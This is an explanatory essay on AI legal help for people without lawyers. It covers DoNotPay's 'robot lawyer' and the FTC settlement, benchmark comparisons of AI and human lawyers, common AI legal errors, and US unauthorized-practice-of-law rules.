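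In a more recent test, Arizona has since 2021 licensed alternative business structures, which provide legal services and can have owners who are not lawyers. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that more than a dozen of these firms face accusations of harming clients or breaking consumer law, and that only two had been disciplined, both mildly. Stanford researchers earlier found little evidence of harm in Arizona or in Utah, where the sandbox had drawn 20 complaints by April 2025.

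Both accounts may be right. The Stanford team relied on official complaints and disciplinary orders, while the newspaper interviewed clients and read court records. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, says she has seen no data on whether these firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. Still, Arizona's experience shows that a licence protects people poorly if the regulator does not enforce it, and that a low number of complaints does not prove clients are safe.

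### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Whether an AI lawyer is "better than nothing" depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose the tenant would have accepted a fair settlement offer from her landlord. If the AI wrongly tells her she has a winning defence, she could lose both the money and the home. If a right answer would improve her position by $2,000 and a wrong one would cost her $6,000, the AI has to be right more than 75% of the time for her to be better off, on average, asking it.

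Even a fairly unreliable AI could help someone who would otherwise ignore a debt lawsuit, because a person who was going to lose by default has little left to lose from a bad answer. Courts in several places report default judgments in 90% to 95% of such cases, and Engstrom and Knowlton cite an audit of 100 cases in one county in which 15% had errors serious enough that no default judgment should have followed. Similarly, an AI that wrongly calls a good claim worthless does great harm to a person who was about to file it, but almost none to a person who didn't know the claim existed.

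Reformers are therefore right about many people without a lawyer, but not all. Even human help does not always leave people better off. In one randomised trial, an offer of help from law students delayed people's unemployment claims without improving their chances, but in another, Massachusetts tenants who got access to a lawyer did better than those who did not. The NCSC paper concedes that few AI tools have been rigorously studied, and it calls for testing to confirm that they will not leave people worse off.

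### Where the three camps part

Optimists such as Vinod Khosla expect the software to become accurate enough for a tenant to rely on. Defenders of licensing doubt that it will account for facts she does not know to mention. Reformers want companies to test it on problems like hers.

They also disagree about legality. Bar bodies would let only licensed people advise her on her own notice, the NCSC would let at least some software do so, and Khosla leaves the matter to politics. They differ on liability as well. A lawyer's client can sue for malpractice, and the NCSC's registered companies could not disclaim responsibility, though they would not have to carry insurance. The optimists' promises don't settle the question of liability.

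Reformers give confidentiality too little attention. The data security the NCSC would require might protect the tenant's conversations from hackers, but it would not stop her landlord's lawyer from demanding them in court.

The camps disagree most about how AI affects its users, and each relies on indirect evidence. Optimists cite what the models can do, practising lawyers cite the failures brought to them, and reformers cite studies of trained humans. A better test would be whether tenants who use AI keep their homes more often than similar tenants who do not.

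## DoNotPay, the company that sold a "robot lawyer"

Nobody had run a test of that kind when DoNotPay began selling subscriptions to Americans in 2019. The company called its product "the world's first robot lawyer", and it was the first prominent attempt to sell the public something like what Vinod Khosla later promised for free. The company's founder, Joshua Browder, had started in 2015 with a free website for parking tickets, which suit software unusually well.

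### Why parking tickets were a good place to start

Browder was 18 and about to leave London for Stanford University when he built the site. He had collected 30 parking tickets around his school and estimated that he had spent about a hundred hours writing appeals. Troup Buchanan (2015) described the first version in *Teenager creates website allowing motorists to fight parking tickets in just minutes*. A driver chose from 12 options, typed in a few details and got a letter of appeal to the local council, all in under a minute.

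Later versions asked the questions in a chat window. According to Quartz's *An AI-powered chatbot has overturned 160,000 parking tickets*, Browder and some volunteer traffic lawyers had listed the most common reasons for dismissing a ticket. The software went through the list, asking, for example, whether a parking sign was easy to see. If an answer matched a ground of appeal, the software put that ground and the driver's details into a standard letter. Dan Lear, a Seattle lawyer who had parked by an oddly painted fire hydrant, got a 500-word letter this way within minutes, and the city let him off.

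This works for parking tickets because the grounds for cancelling one are limited, and the driver usually knows the relevant facts or can go back and check the sign. The appeal process is also very structured, as The Register noted in *Chatbot lawyer shreds $2.5m in parking tickets* (2016). A bad letter costs the driver little more than the fine, which is often less than a lawyer would charge to contest it. The tenant with a three-day notice also has a form with boxes to tick, but she may not know which facts matter, her landlord will argue back, and she could lose her home if she makes a mistake.

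In June 2016 Browder said that DoNotPay had won 160,000 of 250,000 contests in London and New York, or 64%. People who later tried to check his numbers could not confirm them. The 64% rate is also well above the 44% that Eha (2016), in *You Can Now Appeal Parking Tickets Via Bot in New York City*, had reported for about 101,000 British appeals by April. To reach 64% by June, DoNotPay would have needed to win about 78% of the next 149,000 contests, unless many of the earlier appeals were still undecided.

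David Colarusso, a lawyer and data scientist, examined an even earlier claim of 86,000 appeals and 30,000 cancelled fines. Techdirt's *Here's The Article We Didn't Run Back In 2017 About DoNotPay* contains his findings. Browder told him that the 86,000 were letters the software had generated, and that drivers had probably never sent 10 to 20% of them. Browder had estimated the number of cancelled fines from a poll of users, and those who won may have been more willing to answer. He refused to share the data. Colarusso did not accuse him of deliberate deception and thought the public numbers might be true.

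Even if DoNotPay users did win 64% of their appeals, many might have won with a letter of their own. Los Angeles dismissed about 40% of challenged tickets anyway, according to NHPR's *'Robot Lawyer' Makes The Case Against Parking Tickets* (2017). The tool could also have helped by encouraging appeals from people who would otherwise have paid. Colarusso looked for an increase in challenges in five London councils and found a rise of less than 3% overall, though he warned that the sample was too small to be conclusive.

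### From parking tickets to divorce

At first Browder was careful about harder problems. In 2016 he told Quartz that his planned tool for refugees would give them information but stay out of the legal process, because a mistake in an asylum application would be too serious. A year later he announced that DoNotPay would cover 1,000 areas of law, including landlord-tenant disputes and discrimination at work.

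The company eventually charged $36 every two months for a membership that offered help with divorce settlements, restraining orders, trusts and lawsuits in small claims court. It had a separate plan for small businesses at $49.99 a month. The American Bar Association gave DoNotPay an award in 2020 for its work for people of modest means, according to the ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz put in $28 million.

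A divorce settlement needs far more than a longer list of questions, because the software would have to account for the couple's property, their children and their state's law, and notice when an answer raised a new issue. A parking ticket rarely requires any of this, so DoNotPay's success with tickets was poor evidence that it could handle a divorce.

### The earpiece plan

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Browder proposed using AI in a courtroom. Under the plan described in NPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court, then came the jail threats* (2023), a defendant contesting a speeding ticket in California would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing. AI models would write replies, and a small speaker would play them into his ear for him to repeat to the judge. The hearing was scheduled for 22 February 2023.

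The judge was not supposed to know about the AI. *A.I. chatbot lawyer backs away from first court case defense after threats* (Hearing, 2023) reported that DoNotPay meant to get around courtroom bans on electronic devices by relying on accessibility rules for people with hearing difficulties. In January, Browder also offered $1 million to any lawyer who would argue a case before the US Supreme Court by repeating what the AI said through AirPods. He wanted to answer critics who thought traffic court was too easy a test.

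On 25 January he called off the traffic case. He said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution for unauthorized practice of law and that he could spend six months in jail. He would not name the officials or their states, so his account is the only source for the details of the threat. California's state bar told NPR that it regularly warns potential violators of possible prosecution, and that law enforcement decides whether to prosecute.

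California's bar had been investigating DoNotPay since November 2021. According to a later *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Browder promised the bar in January 2022 that the company would stop advertising the world's first robot lawyer. A year after that promise, he was publicly preparing to use one in court.

DoNotPay's software also needed a recording of the hearing to respond, but federal courts do not allow people to record live proceedings, and state courts often forbid it. This would probably have been a problem in the speeding case however good the AI's arguments were. The hearing never took place, so it is not evidence of whether an AI could have won.

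### What one customer found

Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, paid for a DoNotPay membership in January 2023 and asked for three documents: a letter demanding compensation for defamation, a divorce settlement and a small claims lawsuit. She described the results in two posts, including Tewson (2023), *AI Lawyer Has A Sad*. DoNotPay promised the defamation letter in an hour and the divorce settlement in eight, but neither had arrived two days later. It changed her lawsuit, without explanation, into a letter demanding payment for breach of contract.

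Tewson had made up facts that raised obvious legal problems. The defendant lived in Canada, so it was unclear which court could hear the case. The contract dated from 2019, so it might have been too late to sue, and the claim of about $17,000 might have exceeded the small claims limit. The letter addressed none of these problems. It also offered the defendant a payment plan that Tewson had never agreed to, at a lower interest rate than she could have charged where she lived. She wrote that there was "literally nothing AI about this."

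Tewson suspected that people were preparing the two missing documents by hand. Browder told her that nobody typed the letters out and that the software generally produced them instantly, which left the delay unexplained. He said the company had flagged her account for inauthentic activity, and he refunded her money. After further posts, DoNotPay banned her and changed its terms of service to make users responsible for damage from "test disputes".

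One letter based on invented facts is a small sample, but most of its faults came from questions the software left out, which is the failure that defenders of licensing predict. Browder dismissed the criticism as "a bit of a nothingburger" in an interview with Ambrogi, and later compared Tewson's findings to a drop in the ocean beside the tens of thousands of people he said he had helped. That comparison would be more persuasive with data on how those people's cases ended.

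### The private lawsuits

Customers and a law firm brought three federal cases against DoNotPay in 2023, and Tewson went to a New York state court to seek documents for a case of her own.

| Who sued, and where | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A customer, San Francisco | Unlicensed legal work, and documents too badly drafted to use | DoNotPay agreed to settle in June 2024 |
| A customer, Los Angeles | A subscription that was "nearly impossible" to cancel | Judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in July 2023 |
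| MillerKing, a law firm, Illinois | Unlicensed legal work and false advertising | Judge dismissed the complaint in November 2023 |
| Tewson, New York | Request for documents before suing | Judge refused in March 2023 |

In the Los Angeles case, DoNotPay relied on a clause in its terms that requires customers to arbitrate disputes and bars them from suing as a group, unless they opt out within 30 days. It also asked for arbitration in the San Francisco case, where the customer's lawyers pointed out that DoNotPay itself sold a tool, DoNotSign, that warned people about such clauses.

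MillerKing sued on behalf of American law firms. It lost because it could not show that it had lost any clients to DoNotPay or that DoNotPay had damaged its reputation, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge tosses UPL suit against 'robot lawyer' DoNotPay*. The judge refused to assume that DoNotPay's new customers would otherwise have gone to MillerKing. This seems sensible, because many people who pay $18 a month for legal help would probably never have hired a lawyer. MillerKing's claim of unauthorized practice also failed because the firm had not shown harm, and the judge did not decide whether DoNotPay had broken the licensing rules.

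None of the other cases in the table produced such a decision. California's bar went furthest, sending DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023 that alleged unauthorized practice of law. The company replied the same day that it had taken down every product that generated legal documents and every mention of a robot lawyer on its website and social media. But the FTC found "robot lawyer" advertising in Apple's and Google's app stores that November.

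### The FTC's case

The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay and a proposed settlement in September 2024. Federal law forbids deceptive advertising, and the FTC treats a factual claim about a product as deceptive if the company lacks good evidence for it when it makes the claim. The FTC therefore did not have to prove that DoNotPay's software was worse than a lawyer. A company breaks the law if it advertises that its software works like a lawyer without ever having checked, even if the software later turns out to do so.

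According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features performed like a human lawyer. The FTC also alleged that the company's employees had not tested the accuracy of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and that it had not hired or retained any lawyers to do so. DoNotPay had connected its service to ChatGPT, but the FTC alleged that none of its technology was trained on a complete and current collection of US law.

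According to the complaint, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase about what happened. The chatbot invited further questions or concerns but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about profile settings. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

DoNotPay also advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. Its site displayed praise for the robot lawyer that it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student wrote it for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

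The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, the price of about 900 annual memberships at $216 each. This was a small sum for a company that had raised $28 million. DoNotPay also had to notify everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not advertise that a product works like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has reliable evidence. That evidence must come from tests or similar studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts.

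The order binds only DoNotPay, but the law behind it applies to any company that advertises to American consumers. If a company tells the tenant that its chatbot will answer an eviction claim as well as a housing lawyer would, it needs evidence about answers to eviction claims. Positive reviews would probably not be enough, since a tenant may not know that her answer left out a good defence. Khosla's forecast of free lawyers by 2033 is different because it does not describe a product on sale.

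### How far the settlement reaches

DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no judge weighed the evidence. A spokesperson said the case concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago" out of millions, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC reported that subscribers had complained of unusable documents, but it did not identify anyone who lost a case because of one.

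The settlement does not decide whether DoNotPay practised law without a licence. The FTC mentioned California's investigation in its complaint but brought no charge over it. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained that his vote to punish DoNotPay did not endorse the California bar's position and that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted, much as the reformers do, that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one.

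The order also doesn't require the software to be good, so DoNotPay could sell a mediocre letter-writing tool as long as it described the tool honestly. One advocacy group asked the FTC to require warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and another asked for regular audits. The FTC declined both requests in its letters to people who had commented on the settlement (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025). It considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient.

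The case is also weak evidence about what AI can do now. The FTC examined a service sold mainly between 2021 and 2023, and much of it seems to have worked by filling in templates. A current chatbot would very likely ask Tewson why her defendant was in Canada. It would take accuracy tests to show whether its answer would then be right, and DoNotPay never ran any.

DoNotPay began to retreat from law well before the settlement. In January 2023 Browder said that it would concentrate on medical bills, unwanted subscriptions and credit reports, and that June its website replaced the robot lawyer with "Your AI Consumer Champion". Techdirt noted that the company was still using much the same description when the FTC announced the case in September 2024. A DoNotPay spokesperson said that the company had long since discontinued the services in dispute. Browder defended the new business by arguing that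 no lawyer "will get out of bed to help you with a $400 refund". He is probably right. A refund claim, like a parking ticket, usually turns on a few known facts, and the customer loses little if the letter fails.

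## How accurate AI legal work is

DoNotPay never checked whether its software performed like a lawyer, but researchers and testing companies have since tested many AI systems on legal work. They have measured three things that people often confuse, and the results can differ a lot: how well an AI does a set task alone, how well a lawyer works with AI, and how well a person without legal training does with it. An AI may answer a carefully worded question very well and still fail a tenant who doesn't mention that her landlord taped the notice to her door. A lawyer using the same AI could ask her about the notice and correct the answer.

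### AI working alone

The tests closest to ordinary people's questions date from October and November 2026. The testing company Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures ran one on civil legal problems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* covers immigration law. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of Singapore law by Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and a Singapore government agency. In all three, experts listed what a good answer should contain, and a model's score is the share of that list it covered.

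| Test | Models | Questions or scenarios | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil legal problems in six US states | 23 | 252 | 76.4% (Qwen 3.8 Max) |
| US immigration law | 25 | 262 | 75.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Singapore law | 19 | 1,860 | 77.8% (best model with web search) |

The best scores are similar, but the tests are too different for that to mean much. For the civil problems, Vals AI had set 80% as the minimum for a dependable first contact, and all 23 models scored below that. The top three were too close to rank, so Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which came first, may not be better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came second.

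Models explained the law much better than they helped people act on it. In the civil test, they met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific local service, such as a legal aid office. Most offered national directories instead. A tenant with a Wednesday deadline would have to work out which of the listed offices covers her address.

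On the immigration questions, every model was better at stating general rules (legal information) than at applying them to the person asking (legal advice). Even the best model met only 63.9% of the criteria for some of the people with the most to lose, including those with Temporary Protected Status, which temporarily protects them from deportation.

Cheap models do nearly as well as expensive ones. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.11 per immigration question, while MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, cost two cents and scored 67.5%, eight percentage points lower. This supports Vinod Khosla's argument that the cost of advice will fall to almost nothing, although the lower score could reflect missing advice as important as a warning not to leave the country.

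Software graded at least two of these tests. An automated grader scored the civil conversations, and a panel of three AI models scored the Singapore answers. Scale AI chose its panel by comparing it with human experts, but a lawyer might still notice errors that the panel missed.

### AI against lawyers and professors

A score of 76% is hard to judge without knowing how a human lawyer would do on the same questions. In the studies that compare the two, AI has generally performed well.

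In June 2026, Stanford researchers published a study in which 16 US law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions of the kind students ask. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from an AI. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time. They also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*.

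This is strong evidence that AI explains contract law well, because the graders teach the subject. But students' questions rarely depend on the messy facts of someone's own dispute, so the result applies more to legal information than to legal advice.

The best comparison with practising lawyers dates from July 2025, when Vals AI put 200 research questions, most of them from large US law firms, to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%, according to Vals AI's *VLAIR*.

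ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products, scoring 80% against their 78% to 81%. The specialised products did better mainly at citing good sources. A tenant using an ordinary chatbot would therefore have lost little accuracy, at least on this kind of question, but would have had more trouble checking the answer.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI products scored higher than lawyers on the benchmark. The lawyers scored lower partly because of how they write. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits. The lawyers gave a short answer that didn't properly explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products described the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers also received fewer zeros, the mark for a missing or wrong answer, and a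 client might well prefer a short, correct answer to a long one that may be wrong.

Lawyers did better than the AI products when a question depended on context. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers recognized that the subject was securities and scored 100%, while some of the products answered as if it were real estate.

The study had other weaknesses. Companies could withdraw their product before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. The study also didn't let anyone ask or answer follow-up questions, which is a large part of a lawyer's job.

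In contract drafting, too, AI tools do better than lawyers at some things and worse at others. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a comparison in which every AI tool correctly copied a 10% penalty into a contract, while one lawyer wrote 9%. Only the human lawyer extracted a company's full details from a screenshot. Humans took nearly 13 minutes per task, compared with seconds for the AI tools.

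AI has improved quickly at some legal work. In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers still beat the AI tools at editing contracts and searching company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The tools did well on easy cases but fell behind on complex ones.

### Older figures that still circulate

Many people first heard that AI could do legal work when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and Sharifullina, 2026) notes that researchers have used bar exam results as a proxy for legal knowledge and practical skill. The exam is a poor guide to how well an AI would advise the tenant, because each question supplies the facts that matter.

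Another older test, Vals AI's *LegalBench*, now hardly separates good models. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6% in October 2026, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.0%. This small gap probably reflects the test's limits more than the pace of progress.

A Stanford study of tools from 2024 found that three specialised legal research products gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Critics of legal AI often cite this study. The Kansas defence lawyer Brandan Davies did so in December 2026, for example, in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026). The three specialised products that Vals AI tested in 2025 averaged 80% for accuracy, but Vals AI asked different questions and gave partial marks, so the two results cannot show whether the tools improved. Vals AI's comparison with lawyers is more informative, because it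 shows that people also lose many marks on such questions.

### Lawyers working with AI

Most trials of people working with AI use law students, who may not behave quite like experienced lawyers. The most recent trial is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The paper found that, of 188 cases where the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and in another 10% the amount awarded was too high.

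Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passage in the case file that supports its recommendation. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it. Students who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They gained most where they would otherwise have had to search through many pages. The researchers also mention an earlier trial with 206 students. AI highlighting cut task time by 30% in that trial, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, so the way software presents its help seems to matter a good deal.

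A tool like this could protect people who never consult a chatbot. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond to the lawsuit, so usually only the court checks for mistakes.

Another 2026 trial examined whether AI stops students from thinking for themselves. About 100 upper-level law students had to combine several legal sources, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who had used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away. This suggests that AI helped them understand the material.

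The largest gains come from a trial of two older tools. Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research product. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that both tools clearly improved the quality of the work, and that productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

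*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reported an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made people much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Better models therefore seem to have improved quality as well as speed. Both o1-preview and that version of Vincent AI date from 2024, so current models would probably help more.

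### How the answers go wrong

The best-known error is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case or passage that does not exist. A language model writes text that resembles its training data, and case citations follow such a regular pattern of names and numbers that a false one looks just like a real one. According to Vals AI, by October 2025 there had been more than 370 reported incidents worldwide in which practitioners used AI and submitted court papers containing invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Courts have punished some of the lawyers responsible.

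Search tools have reduced invented cases and facts more clearly than any other error. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a legal database and the model writes its answer from them. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent AI produced about as many invented cases and facts as students without AI. Students using o1-preview, which had no such database, wrote deeper analysis but included some invented material.

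A real case that the AI has misread is harder to catch. The tenant might look up the case, find it on a court's website and feel reassured, although the judge never said what the chatbot claims. Davies gives this as an example of an error that readers can easily miss. Search does not prevent it, because the model can find the right judgment and still misunderstand it. Software can help by showing the exact passage it relied on, as the Los Angeles assistant does, but somebody still has to read and understand that passage.

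An answer can also be correct in one state but wrong in the user's. Davies describes clients facing charges in Kansas who send him a promising ruling from Tennessee, which he has to check against Kansas law. In Vals AI's comparison with lawyers, scores were on average 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction's law to search. A chatbot doesn't get that information when a tenant types "my landlord gave me three days" without naming California.

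Models are less reliable on recent law than their overall scores indicate. In Vals AI's immigration test, they met 64.0% of the criteria on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Models learn from text collected up to a certain date, and far more of that text covers older rules. This could easily harm the tenant. A chatbot that had learned California's old way of counting the days would give her a deadline two days too early. An English tenant could be told the law as it stood before May 2026.

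Web search helps models with new law, but they still miss much of it. The best model with web search met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent immigration rules. Much of that law is in agency memos and scattered decisions, which a search may not find or a model may not recognise as important. In Singapore, web search raised the average score from 53.8% to 63.0%, but models still met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the right rule. OpenAI's Astra for Law, which has its own legal search index, did better than ordinary web search but still got many research questions wrong.

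The hardest problem is probably facts that the user never thought to mention. Scale AI tested this by writing 760 questions that leave out something essential. For example, a driver asks about the penalty for speeding but does not give the speed, the type of vehicle or the demerit points already on the licence. Without web search, models answered without asking any questions in about 39% of such scenarios. They also asked questions in about 28% of the scenarios that already contained enough information.

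Getting models to ask more questions would not be enough. Sehwag reports that even when a model with web search had asked about every missing fact, it reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time. In the immigration test, models that asked more questions did not give better legal guidance.

Defenders of licensing have good evidence on this point, although these tests do not measure how often busy human lawyers forget to ask.

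### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI drafts the tenant's answer to the eviction claim, and the draft makes ten statements of law, each with a 95% chance of being right. If one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about two drafts in five would contain at least one mistake. For 95% of drafts to be free of mistakes, each statement would need about a 99.5% chance of being right.

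However, legal errors are rarely independent. Suppose 100 such drafts contain 10 statements each, and 50 of the 1,000 statements are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 60 drafts have no errors. If the AI applies the wrong state's law to five drafts and gets everything in them wrong, the other 95 have no errors. If the 50 errors are in 50 different drafts, only 50 drafts have no errors.

Real errors probably cluster, because one misunderstanding affects several statements. An AI that wrongly counts the weekend will give the tenant the wrong last day to pay and the wrong first day her landlord can sue. Clustering makes error-free drafts more common than the 60% figure implies, but it also means that drafts with errors contain more of them.

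A second opinion from another chatbot is also less useful when the rules are recent. Together, the 25 models in the immigration test met about 93% of the criteria, because one model often got right what another had missed. But they met only about 29% of the criteria on rules from 2025 and 2026. If three chatbots give the tenant the same deadline, it may be correct, but it may also come from an old rule that was in all their training data.

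Test results show the same gap between average scores and fully correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 met 75.4% of the immigration criteria but met every criterion on only 26.3% of questions. The gap is wider for long documents. In May 2026, the legal software company Harvey released a test with more than 1,200 tasks modelled on law firm work. Leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of them (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). Claude Fable 5 later fully completed 13.3% (LLM Stats, *Legal Agent Benchmark*).

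These figures make the models look less useful than they are. Harvey's test has about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task, and a model fails a task if it misses any of them. A model that met 96% of the criteria, with its misses scattered at random, would complete fewer than one task in ten. But it would miss only two or three criteria per task on average, and a lawyer might be delighted with a draft that needed so few corrections.

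The arithmetic also gives every mistake equal weight. A judge will probably find the right statute if the AI gives the wrong section number, but a tenant who gets the wrong deadline for filing the answer could lose by default, even if the other nine statements are correct.

### A layperson with the same AI

*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by one of the *AI-Powered Lawyering* researchers, argues that the right benchmark is whether lawyers who use AI do better than similar lawyers who do not, rather than how AI performs alone. That comparison makes sense for a law firm choosing software, but it doesn't cover the tenant, who has no lawyer to use the AI for her.

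People without legal training cannot expect the gains that law students get from AI. In the GPT-4 trial, AI improved the work of the least skilled students the most, when it helped at all, but even a weak law student knows that a case from another state may not apply and that a deadline depends on how the notice arrived. Lawyers also learn to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers, which the American Arbitration Association lists as skills that help people get better results from AI.

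The tests of AI alone are also inconclusive. In the civil test, GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and Scale AI also used a simulated user. A simulated user can supply a missing fact as soon as the model asks, while a frightened tenant may misunderstand the question, guess at the date or stop after the first answer. These scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than the same models would get with real people, although a person who knows her own situation well could also correct an AI that has misunderstood it.

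People also tend to ask for the answer they want. Davies warns that defendants who ask a chatbot how to make a charge go away may get little about the prosecutor's evidence in reply. A tenant who asks how to beat her eviction could get an accurate list of defences and still not learn that she should take the landlord's offer.

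## Whether a chatbot may lawfully give legal advice

A chatbot's developer might break the law even if the chatbot gives the tenant the right deadline and defences. In most US states, the rules on unauthorized practice of law (UPL) depend on who gives the advice, so a correct answer from an unlicensed adviser is as unlawful as a wrong one. The problem hardly arises in England and Wales, where anyone may give legal advice, although software that conducted her court case would be carrying out a reserved activity, which generally requires authorisation.

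American judges have not settled how rules against the unauthorized practice of law apply to chatbots. The first such lawsuit against a general-purpose AI tool, Nippon Life v. OpenAI, was filed in March 2026, according to *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a toolkit for regulators (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026). It was still pending in October. Until a court rules, developers have to reason from definitions written for people and from a few cases about much simpler software.

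### What a judge would ask

A judge must first determine what work the state reserves for lawyers. The Illinois Supreme Court defined the practice of law broadly in 1933, to include any legal advice to a client and any legal step taken on the client's behalf. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) relies on that definition in its complaint against OpenAI. New York's highest court uses a narrower definition, under which a person practises law by giving legal advice or opinions "directed to particular clients". Anyone in New York may therefore publish a guide to evictions, but only a lawyer may tell a particular tenant how to respond to her eviction notice.

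Whether a chatbot's answer is lawful therefore depends largely on whether it is tailored to one person's facts. A New York court once held that a paralegal had practised law by using independent judgment to help a client fill in a form without a lawyer's supervision. A chatbot that works out a tenant's deadline from how her landlord delivered the notice is also tailoring its answer to her case.

Developers could avoid the problem by keeping their answers general, but the software would be much less useful without the case-specific advice that the law reserves to lawyers. Bednarz and colleagues report that use of a traffic-ticket tool at the Los Angeles Superior Court more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each driver's citation. A family law chatbot that had no access to the facts of a case was only 60% accurate, too unreliable to release.

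The judge also has to decide who is practising law. Software cannot hold a licence or go to prison, so the obvious candidate is the company behind it. Colorado's rules remove most of the doubt by defining unauthorized practice to include owning or controlling "a website, application, software, bot, or other technology" that interactively provides services involving legal judgment. In states without such wording, judges have to look to older cases.

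### Older cases about simpler software

In re Reynoso, a 2007 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, is the case that should worry developers most. A man had paid a website to turn his answers into bankruptcy papers. The software chose which of his property to protect from creditors, supplied the legal citations and decided where each piece of information went. The site also advertised legal expertise. The court held that the company behind it had practised law without a licence, even though the advice was automated. The court limited its ruling to that system, but a current chatbot does everything that software did and much more.

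Janson v. LegalZoom (2011) is less clear. LegalZoom turned customers' answers to an online questionnaire into wills and other documents, and a federal judge in Missouri refused to dismiss most of a claim that this was unauthorized practice of law. Missouri allows companies to sell blank forms with instructions, but the judge thought LegalZoom had gone further, mainly because its employees reviewed customers' answers. A chatbot developer could argue that no employee reads the chatbot's answers, though it would be strange if removing human review made a service more lawful. LegalZoom settled before there was a final decision.

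Lola v. Skadden (2015) may help developers, but the order does not bind later courts. A lawyer hired to review documents wanted overtime pay, which he could not get if the work counted as practising law. The appeals court in New York let his case proceed, reasoning that someone who only does tasks that a machine could do entirely by itself is not practising law. Taken literally, this would mean that no chatbot can ever practise law, and that law practice shrinks whenever software improves. The court was probably not trying to decide anything so broad, since the case was about overtime pay.

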